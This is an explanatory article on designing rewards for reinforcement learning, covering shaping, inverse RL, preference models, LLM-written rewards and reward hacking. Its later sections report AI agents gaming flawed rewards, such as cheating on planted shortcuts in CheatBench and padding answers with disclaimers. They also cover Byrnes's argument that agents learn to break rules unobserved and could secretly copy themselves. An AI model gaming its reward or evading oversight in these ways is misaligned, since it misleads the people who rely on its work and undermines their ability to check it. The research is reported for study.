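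Even the better potential sometimes failed. On a course with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the narrower view got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected this was because negative potentials give the agent a small reward for standing still (0.01 per step at the start of their course). Adding a constant to all the potentials turned that reward into a small penalty, but the loops remained. An earlier paper, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), had found that such a shift can make shaping more effective on grids and two standard control problems, so it seems worth trying, though it evidently isn't a reliable fix.

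Other recent work tries to avoid making the designer guess the potential. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's own current value estimates as the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that this helped in some environments and made learning worse in others. *PGPO* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that work through a task over many turns. It estimates a potential for each situation from a group of attempts, and uses the change in potential from one turn to the next as a measure of how much that turn contributed.

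All of these methods assume that the original reward was right. *medR* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to medical records, makes this point about a reward based only on whether the patient dies. If that reward doesn't fully describe good care, preserving its best policy has no benefit. The paper therefore keeps potentials as measures of a patient's condition but uses them to redesign the reward. This is reasonable, but it changes the goal, so it needs the same scrutiny as any other choice of goal.

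### Help that leaves the reward alone

The designer can also build hints about good behaviour into the agent's initial policy or initial values instead of the reward, as the standard textbook cited by Knox and colleagues advises. For an agent that stores its values in a table, Wiewiora recommends starting the entries at the potential, which gives the same result as a potential-based reward without the risk of getting that reward wrong. This is harder with a neural network, which has no separate entry for each state, so potential-based rewards remain useful for networks.

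Demonstrations are another source of starting knowledge. Schaal (1997), in *Learning From Demonstration*, studied how to use them to set an agent's initial values or policy before it learns by trial and error. The shop's agent could start by copying the owner's past orders. If the owner has always ordered four, the agent starts with a mediocre policy but still has the right goal. But it has to keep exploring, or it will go on ordering four.

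A designer who controls the environment can start the agent on easier versions of the task. On the obstacle course, the agent could start one step from the finish, then gradually farther back, so that it reaches the reward early and often. Randløv returned to this idea in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (2000). A simulated bicycle, for instance, could start with physics that make it hard to tip over and become more realistic as the agent improves. Such changes are easy to make in a simulator but often impossible in a working business. The agent may also learn habits on the easy version it later has to unlearn.

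Fading hints change the reward temporarily. The designer starts with a bonus and reduces it to zero during training, so that the agent ends up learning from the original reward alone. However, the agent may spend most of its training on the wrong behaviour. If the checkpoint bonus falls steadily from 1 to 0, looping back and forth earns more reward than finishing until the bonus drops to about 0.2, about 80% of the way through the schedule. If the designer has also been reducing exploration, as is common, the agent may no longer try enough other actions to discover the finish.

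Fading a potential avoids this problem. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential throughout training, relying on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. The added rewards still cancel as long as the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same as the potential added when it arrived. This guarantee doesn't cover a bonus that merely shrinks over time.

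It is less clear how fast a hint can safely change. Many algorithms store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, so an agent may still be training on bonuses from an old version of the hint. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compared twelve families of methods that change the reward during training and concluded that the relationship between the speed of change and the stability of learning is still unresolved.

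## Learning a reward from people or having a model write it

A potential-based hint preserves the goal the reward already expresses, so it doesn't help an owner who can't express the goal as a reward. The cake shop's owner may recognize a good day without knowing how large a penalty the reward should give for a disappointed customer. Researchers have found ways to estimate that penalty from what the owner does, from which of two days the owner prefers, or from a flawed reward the owner has already written. They have also had language models write the reward as program code.

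### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations of good behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them.

Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many different rewards explain the same behaviour, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the shop's owner orders six cakes every day, and an observer wants to work out the charge $c$ that the owner puts on each customer turned away. Six is the best order for any charge below 8, so charges of 0 and 7 fit the demonstrations equally well. Doubling every reward or adding a potential-based bonus doesn't change the fit. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because every policy is then optimal.

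Early methods looked for the reward under which the demonstrations beat all other policies by the widest margin. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, introduced in 2008, instead assumes that people usually choose well but sometimes don't. The probability of a whole course of action $\tau$ (tau) is

$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is its total reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The demonstrator's lapses now carry information, because small mistakes should be common and large ones rare. In the one-step shop, the expected score of each order can take the place of $R(\tau)$. With a charge of 10 the scores are −4, 10.67 and 12, so the formula predicts eight cakes on 79% of days, six on 21% and four almost never. An observer who saw that mixture could work backwards to a charge of 10.

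This works only if the lapses are real mistakes. If the owner orders six on one day in five because rain is forecast, an observer who ignores the weather will wrongly count those sensible orders as lapses.

Calculating $Z$ also takes a lot of computation, because it covers every possible course of action. The calculation can be exact in small problems, but larger ones need estimates from samples. A popular alternative is to train a network to tell the demonstrator's actions from the agent's, while the agent learns to act in ways the network can't distinguish from the demonstrator's. The designer can then extract a reward from the network.

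Inverse reinforcement learning is most attractive when people can do a task well but can't list everything they are balancing, as with driving smoothly in traffic. Copying their actions would be simpler, but a reward can still apply after circumstances change. If cakes became cheaper, an agent that knew the owner's charge could work out a new order, whereas one that had only copied the owner would keep ordering six. But the method needs plenty of expert demonstrations, and it can carry over the expert's mistakes, such as always underestimating the cost of losing customers.

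### Learning from comparisons

People can often say which of two results they prefer even if they couldn't have produced either. A designer can show them pairs of short recordings, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the total rewards of the two recordings, the probability that a person prefers B is

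$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{\exp(R(B))}{\exp(R(A)) + \exp(R(B))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(A) - R(B)\big)}$$

Suppose the shop ordered six cakes on day A and eight customers came, so it made 24 and turned two people away. On day B it ordered eight and six customers came, so it made 12 and turned nobody away. Let the reward model be

$$R = \frac{\text{profit} - c \times \text{customers turned away}}{10}$$

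With $c = 5$, day A scores 1.4 and day B scores 1.2, so the model predicts a 45% chance that the owner picks B. If the owner does pick B, training raises $c$ to make that answer more likely. With $c = 10$, the scores are 0.4 and 1.2, and the chance rises to 69%. If the owner picks B in 69% of many such comparisons, the best estimate of $c$ is 10.

That estimate depends on the 10 in the denominator, which sets how much inconsistency we assume in the owner's choices. With 20 instead, the same answers would imply a charge of 14. If the owner picked B every time, this pair alone would push the charge up without limit. The designer therefore needs varied comparisons, including some where only the profit differs.

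Comparisons between recordings of equal length also can't show whether the model's reward is off by the same constant at every step. The constant is harmless if the agent can't affect how long an episode lasts. If it can, the agent may learn to stall when the constant is positive, or to finish as soon as possible when it is negative.

Comparisons suit tasks such as making a robot's walk look natural, where writing a formula is hard but judging a video is easy. They still take people's time. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that has not yet been peer-reviewed, notes that human judgements are inconsistent, vary between people and depend on what the judges can see. Ratings on a scale carry more information than comparisons, but people may use the scale differently. Some systems save human effort by using a vision-language model, which handles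 both images and text, to compare pictures of the results. But a picture may not show whether a robot hand is gripping a cup firmly.

### Accurate on test data but wrong in use

Developers can test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. In the shop, a model can get all of these right and still teach the agent the wrong order. Suppose the owner's true charge is 10 but the model has learned 7. There are nine kinds of day:

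| Cakes ordered | Customers | Score with a charge of 10 | Score with a charge of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | −8 | −8 |
| 4 | 8 | −24 | −12 |

Both columns rank the days in the same order, apart from one tie in the owner's scores. The model therefore predicts every comparison correctly, at least when the owner answers consistently. But with a charge of 7, ordering six averages 12.67 and ordering eight averages 12, so the agent orders six, which loses 1.33 a day by the owner's standard. The comparisons showed which days were better but not by how much. The agent needs the sizes of these differences because each order can lead to several kinds of day, and it chooses between orders by their average reward.

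Rare actions cause a different problem. Suppose another reward model predicts the owner's score from the order alone. The shop ordered four cakes on only one day in a hundred, and each of those days happened to have only four customers. The model therefore predicts a score of 16 for ordering four, when the true average is −4. If its other predictions are exact, its average error across the records is only 0.2. But 16 is now the highest predicted score, so the agent orders four every day and scores an average of 16 a day less than it would by ordering eight.

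Researchers call this shortfall, measured against the best policy on the true objective, regret. For a one-step problem, a short argument connects it to the error on the records:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the reward model's average absolute error and $p_{\min}$ is the rarest action's share of the records. The agent chooses the wrong action only if the errors on that action and on the best one add up to at least the regret. Each of those errors has a weight of at least $p_{\min}$ in the average. In the shop, the limit is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, and the actual regret is 16.

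A small average error is reassuring only if the records contain enough examples of every action the agent might choose, a property called coverage. In a sequential problem, the records must also cover the situations that a new policy would lead to. Holding back some of the records as test data doesn't help, because the test data will have the same gaps.

The 2026 review similarly concludes that agreement between a reward and the task metric on a fixed dataset can't replace testing a policy trained on that reward. Training changes which situations occur and steers the agent towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* distinguishes a class of failures called reward misgeneralization from ambiguous preferences and models of the wrong form. A designer can reduce the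 problem by training a policy, showing people what it does, and adding their new comparisons to the data. In the shop, this would soon show the owner busy days with only four cakes on the shelf.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward has gaps too. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

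Suppose the owner wrote a reward based only on profit while thinking of quiet days, when exactly four customers come. Nobody leaves with nothing on such days, so adding a charge of 10 for each customer who does would not have changed the agent's behaviour. The agent therefore can't conclude from the missing charge that the owner doesn't care about customers who are turned away.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as a probability. A designer with intended weights $w^*$ is more likely to write weights $\tilde{w}$ if they lead to good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde{M}$:

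$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ (phi of xi) lists the outcomes of a course of action $\xi$, much like the metrics in Facebook's records. The average is over what an agent trained on $\tilde{w}$ would do in $\tilde{M}$, and $\beta$ (beta) measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives a probability for each possible set of intended weights. Weights that make no difference in the training environment stay as uncertain as before.

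This uncertainty makes the agent cautious if it plans for the worst plausible weights. Suppose the shop gets busier and the agent considers charges of 0 and 10 plausible. In the worse case, ordering four scores −4, ordering six scores 10.67 and ordering eight scores 12. The agent orders eight, because that score doesn't depend on the weight it is unsure about.

But the worst case depends on the reference point from which scores are measured. If the agent measures every score relative to ordering six, then six always scores 0, while eight scores −5.33 if the charge is 0 and 1.33 if it is 10, so the cautious choice is now six. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compared several reference points, and the average behaviour in the training environment worked best in their tests.

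The main experiment used a grid with dirt, grass and a target. The designer's reward did not account for lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. An agent that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, while the cautious agent mostly avoided it, even when it had no lava sensor and received only raw measurements that differed on lava. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

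The approach seems most useful when the agent will meet situations the designer didn't foresee and a bad action would do much more harm than a missed opportunity. A cautious agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, such as a pot of gold that the designer never mentioned. Working out the probabilities also requires solving a planning problem for many possible rewards, which is hard in a large environment. The original method considered only rewards that are weighted sums of known measurements. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) removes this restriction for the intended reward and assumes only that the designer can assign prior probabilities to possible rewards and update them. But if the possible rewards don't include what the designer wants, the agent can become confident in the wrong one.

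### Having a language model write the reward

The best-known system for writing rewards automatically is Eureka. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the language model GPT-4 a description of a task and the program code that defines the simulated environment, and asked it to write a reward function in the programming language Python. Each round works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards.
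2. The system trains a policy on each one that runs and scores the policy by the task metric.
3. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, along with a record of how each part of its reward and the task metric changed during training.
4. It uses this feedback to write the next 16.

For each environment, Ma and colleagues ran the five-round search five times, for a total of 400 candidates. They tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks and report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of them, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because in their detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. Leaving out the detailed feedback on the parts of the reward lowered the average score on the group of nine by 28.6%.

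Later systems changed how the search works. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranged the candidates in a tree so that the language model could return to promising earlier versions and combine them. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept a library of reward components, estimated how much each one helped, and went back to an earlier library when a round of changes made the results worse. Both papers tested their methods on seven tasks from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator. In the table, 0 is the score from training directly on the task metric and 1 is the score from the experts' reward. Each search was limited to about 80 candidates per task.

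| Language model | Tested by | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Gao and colleagues | 0.63 | 1.70 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | Gao and colleagues | 2.00 | 2.68 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Liu and colleagues | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |

These averages make the newer methods look better than they are. The experts' reward did so badly on one task, opening a cabinet with a robot arm, that a good policy gets a normalized score of nearly 14. Without that task, Eureka, the oldest method, would have the highest average in the last row, at about 1.64 against 1.56 for MLREF and 1.49 for RF-Agent. On ten further tasks with robot hands, MLREF had the highest average success rate, at 71% against 66% for Eureka and 65% for RF-Agent, but it was best on only two of the ten.

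The language model seems to matter at least as much as the search. Eureka scored lower than the experts with GPT-4o-mini but twice as high as them with GPT-4o. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o in their own system, the system kept only 41% of its performance on three tasks, a bigger drop than removing any other part caused.

The search needs many steps of experience, mainly because it trains a policy for every candidate reward. The 2026 review gives an example where the final policy needs 100,000 steps, but the search first tests 20 rewards for 10,000 steps each. The total is 300,000 steps, and a fair comparison would give a human designer a similar budget. A simulator can make those steps easy to collect, but a shop that opens once a day can't test 80 rewards. Some newer methods try to reduce the training needed. CARD, as *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement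 Learning* (2026) describes it, improves the reward code without a full training run in every round. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks so that each reward is simpler to write.

Generated code can also contain errors that don't stop it from running. The review's examples include reading an axis in the wrong direction and continuing to give a shaping reward after an episode has ended. A language model may correctly reward a robot for moving closer to an object but make that reward a hundred times too large. When the best of many candidates is chosen, its score may also be due to luck or quirks of the test. For example, when Liu and colleagues removed parts of their system, the rewards often did well during the search but worse in the final test. Using separate tasks or random seeds for the final test can expose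 this problem.

Eureka and its successors still need a task metric to score the candidate rewards, so someone at the shop must already have decided what a lost customer is worth. These methods are therefore mainly useful for finding good hints. They beat hand-written rewards when success is easy to measure but hard to learn from, and when a fast simulator is available.

Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the metric with a person, who watched a simulated humanoid run and described in words what to change. The resulting policy made the humanoid run a little slower than the policy from the automatic search did, but a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

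## How a learning agent exploits a wrong reward

A person watching a simulated humanoid run can tell that it looks wrong, but the agent has no such check on its reward. When an agent exploits a mistake in its reward, researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples by then.

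The problem is older than reinforcement learning. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975.

Suppose the cake shop's owner doesn't want to estimate what a lost customer costs, and instead rewards the agent for each cake sold. The table's last column gives the owner's real score, which is profit minus 10 for each customer turned away.

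| Order | Average cakes sold | Expected profit | Owner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | −4 |
| 6 | 5.33 | 17.33 | 10.67 |
| 8 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 6 | −60 | −60 |

While the agent can only order 4, 6 or 8 cakes, it correctly learns to order 8. If the owner later allows orders of 20 without changing the reward, the agent has no reason to prefer 8, because both orders sell six cakes on average. But ordering 20 loses 60 a day.

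### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is to leave a desired outcome out of the reward. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Krakovna and colleagues recount that the agent flipped the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face without any stacking. A better reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to line up.

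A reward can also include the right outcomes but give one the wrong weight. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to control cars in a traffic simulator, using a reward that penalized lane changes too little. The agents' true performance dropped sharply as their networks grew. The shop has the same problem if its reward charges 7 per lost customer instead of 10, because the agent then orders six.

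A third kind of error is a proxy that matches the goal in ordinary conditions but diverges from it when an agent optimizes the proxy hard. In another of Pan and colleagues' tests, cars had to merge onto a highway, and the reward was the average speed of all the cars instead of the time people spent commuting. Faster traffic normally means shorter commutes. But the larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the people on the ramp were stuck. Cakes sold is a proxy of this kind, and so is a checkpoint bonus that an agent can collect forever.

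Finally, the agent may be able to influence the measurement. In an experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. A shop's agent would have a similar option if it could switch off the counter at the door on busy days. In the extreme case, called reward tampering, an agent changes the stored reward itself.

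These causes can overlap, but they call for different repairs. More careful weighting won't help if the camera is in the wrong place.

### Better agents, worse results

Pan and colleagues studied whether reward hacking gets worse as agents become more capable. They used four simulated environments: traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine wrong rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents by the true reward. Their main test varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

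| Environment | Error in the reward | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
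| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of total cost | Yes | No |

The sudden drops in true reward are the most worrying result. On the highway ramp, small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly, but networks past a certain size blocked the ramp instead. A designer who had tested only the smaller agents would have found both the proxy and the true reward acceptable, and would have had little warning of what a larger agent would do.

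The reward for the COVID agents left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues point out, however, that strict rules may cause unrest when the public sees few signs of infection.

The precision of the agents' actions mattered as well as network size. When the traffic agents could control their acceleration more finely, their proxy reward stayed about the same but their true reward fell. The proxies weren't obviously bad, since in most cases they remained positively correlated with the true reward, even for trained agents.

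Pan and colleagues wrote these rewards to be wrong, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The diabetes result also depends on whose goal counts as the true one. Their true reward was the patient's expected cost, including insulin and hospital visits, and larger networks reduced the health risk by using more insulin than the savings justified. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead made the patient's health the true reward, as many patients probably would, and put the cost of insulin in the proxy.

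Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

### When a proxy is safe to maximize

Cakes sold and the owner's score rank the three original orders in the same way, so cakes sold might seem a safe reward as long as nobody can order 20. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact test. Two rewards are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that they rank in opposite ways:

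$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising one return can never lower the other.

The shop fails this test even without orders of 20, because a policy can choose at random. A policy that each day orders eight cakes with probability 0.8 and four otherwise sells 5.6 a day on average, compared with 5.33 for ordering six every day. But the owner's score for the random policy is 8.8, compared with 10.67 for ordering six. An agent could therefore increase its reward by switching from six to the random policy, and leave the owner worse off.

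Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. If an agent may use any policy, including random ones, then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Mixing policies mixes their returns in proportion, so the proxy must match the relative sizes of the differences between policies' true returns as well as the order of the policies.

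The theorem shows that if the agent may choose any policy, no reward can ignore some of what the designer cares about and still be safe to improve. This holds even if the agent is limited to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. The result changes only if the agent must choose from certain restricted sets of policies, such as a finite list. If the policies on a finite list don't all behave alike, there is always a safe proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. This proxy may treat two policies as equal where the true reward doesn't, or the other way round, but it never reverses the order of a pair. It needn't be simpler than the true reward or be the proxy the designer has in mind.

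Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the owner values the rooms equally, rewarding the robot for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because the robot never earns more for a result the owner likes less. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because it would then prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have those two clean.

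Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is strict. A reward is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or no algorithm would ever find the pair. So the theorem doesn't predict that an agent will hack a particular reward, but designers who want a guarantee against hacking have to restrict the policies or limit the optimization, unless their proxy ranks every policy correctly.

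### Rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were the goal

Designers are tempted to reward a state because it leads to something good later. This confuses the state's immediate reward with its value, which is the reward the agent can expect in the long run. Even a small mistake of this kind can be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies this confusion, and Van Roy explains it in his Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025).

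The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state that gives no reward. From there it can reach an intermediate state that gives a reward of −1 per step, and then a goal that gives a large reward and returns it to the ordinary state. If the agent spends an average of 100 steps in the ordinary state and the goal gives a reward of 100, a full cycle averages 102 steps and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

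Now the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, because the agent must pass through it to reach the goal. Under this reward, the agent averages about 1.03 per step by completing the cycle and 5 per step by staying in the intermediate state. So it stays there, never reaches the goal, and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as a blend. Apart from scaling and a constant, the designer's reward is

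$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the long-run value and $\beta$ (beta) is the degree of confusion. They prove that for any fixed minimum $\beta$ above zero, however small, a large enough goal and a long enough wait produce the worst possible behaviour.

The long-run value is the ideal potential for a shaping reward, but it does so much damage here because it is given as an ordinary reward. Potential-based shaping would subtract the value again when the agent leaves the state. Suppose the shop's owner thinks that full custom is worth 20 more in future profit than thin custom. That figure is harmless as a potential, but a reward of 20 for every day of full custom would add up to 200 at a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent would give up far more profit to keep those customers than they are worth.

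Rewards learned from people can contain the same error. When people compare two short clips, they often prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but the usual method attributes their choice entirely to rewards inside the clips. Van Roy's example is the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on human comparisons stopped at the top. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed adding the value of the final position to each clip's score, so the method can learn reward and value separately. The later paper warns that separating them perfectly may be too difficult, and that in its example even slight confusion between the two causes severe failure.

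### Language-model agents

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, write code and use tools. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests whether this training makes models more likely to exploit a flawed task, using eight settings. In one, a customer-service model should send every customer a link for rating its work, and it exploits the task if it leaves out the link more often for angry customers. In another, the model can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

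One study compared four openly available models with versions that had received further training by reinforcement learning. In all four pairs the further-trained model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. One of the four pairs also differed in another form of training, so the increase in that pair can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

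*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent agents in ten kinds of work. Most tasks make clear that the user expects honest work, but contain a clue to a way of cheating. In one task, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's data points to a file containing the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the clue.

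Overall cheating scores for the nine agents ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. In one protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, but then opened them in its next action. Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the clues than newer models and cheated less often after finding one.

The scores depend heavily on the setup. Across the nine kinds of work compared, Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% with its developer's own agent software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. Changing one sentence in a chess task sharply reduced cheating. Telling agents not to cheat often helped, but not reliably, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that prohibitions usually reduced gaming without ending it. Their instructions named the exact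 exploit, which a user in ordinary work could rarely do.

Both studies measure what finished models do, so neither shows directly which reward taught them that behavior. But Phan and colleagues cite a case from training in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, rolled back a run after its agents had learned to fill their answers with disclaimers to score well on a reward for honesty.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence on reward hacking as only "weakly plausible". Two studies supported it, but the rates were low and nobody had confirmed that the behaviour emerges under natural conditions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. The newer measurements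 include many more models and show much higher rates, but they don't resolve the concern about artificial conditions, because most of the opportunities to cheat in CheatBench are planted. They are good evidence that current agents will often take a shortcut placed in front of them, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens in everyday use.

### Rewards that see only behaviour

In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that almost every reward in the field depends only on visible behaviour and its results. He argues that such rewards will eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm.

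Byrnes argues that a reward can penalize lying or stealing only when something detects it, so the agent is really penalized for getting caught. During training, some small violations go unnoticed and earn reward, which teaches the agent that breaking rules unobserved generally works. A very capable agent might then apply that lesson to something much bigger, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that learn somewhat as he believes the human brain does, but he thinks the argument would also apply to language models whose abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

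He suggests studying rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking, which is how he thinks the brain's reward system works. For example, people can feel proud just by imagining that a friend would approve.

Inspections may not need to catch every violation if the agent can't predict them. Suppose breaking a rule earns a shop 10 a day, but an inspector visits on a randomly chosen day out of every five and fines the shop 100 for the violation. Breaking the rule then loses the shop 10 a day on average, so the agent learns to obey. This works only if the visits stay unpredictable and the inspector recognizes the violation. If the inspector always comes on Tuesdays, the agent may learn to obey only on Tuesdays.

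Current evidence doesn't clearly show that agents mainly want to avoid getting caught, the motive Byrnes predicts, either. An agent with that motive should cheat less when it suspects a test, but Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated no less often in episodes where they voiced this suspicion. That may only mean that today's agents are bad at hiding, or that they most often become suspicious after finding the planted opportunity to cheat.

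His alternative, a reward based on the agent's thoughts, needs some way to read those thoughts, and the agent might learn to influence that measurement too. I therefore think his argument is a good reason to doubt rewards based on behaviour alone when the agent can tell what the designer will see, but it does not prove that they must fail.

### Staying close, stopping early and adding limits

If designers can't remove every error, they can try to keep the agent from exploiting the ones that remain. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy that people already trust. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces, and they say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. They prove a minimum for how much a new policy $\pi$ improves the true reward:

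$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy and $\pi_0$ the base policy. $J$ is now an average reward per step, each $\sigma$ (sigma) is a standard deviation under the base policy, and $\rho$ (rho) is the correlation. $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. The agent maximizes the right-hand side, which increases with the proxy score and decreases as the new policy moves further from the base policy.

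Suppose the shop's owner has ordered four, six and eight equally often. The correlation between cakes sold and the owner's score, calculated from the average result of each order, is 0.97. The right-hand side is highest for ordering eight every day, where it guarantees an improvement of at least 5.3 a day over the owner's old habit. The actual improvement is 5.8. The owner never ordered 20, so the penalty for it is infinite and rules it out. If the owner had always ordered six, the penalty would rule out eight as well.

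Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments. Higher numbers are better, and those for traffic and diabetes are in thousands.

| Environment | Proxy alone | Base policy | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −599.0 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.94 | not tested |
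| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 2.35 | 5.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented hacking in every task, but in the pandemic task it recovered only about a tenth of the possible improvement. The results also use the best of several penalty strengths, which is harder to find without access to the true reward. A simpler penalty, which compares only the actions chosen in each situation, failed to improve on the base policy in the diabetes task. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

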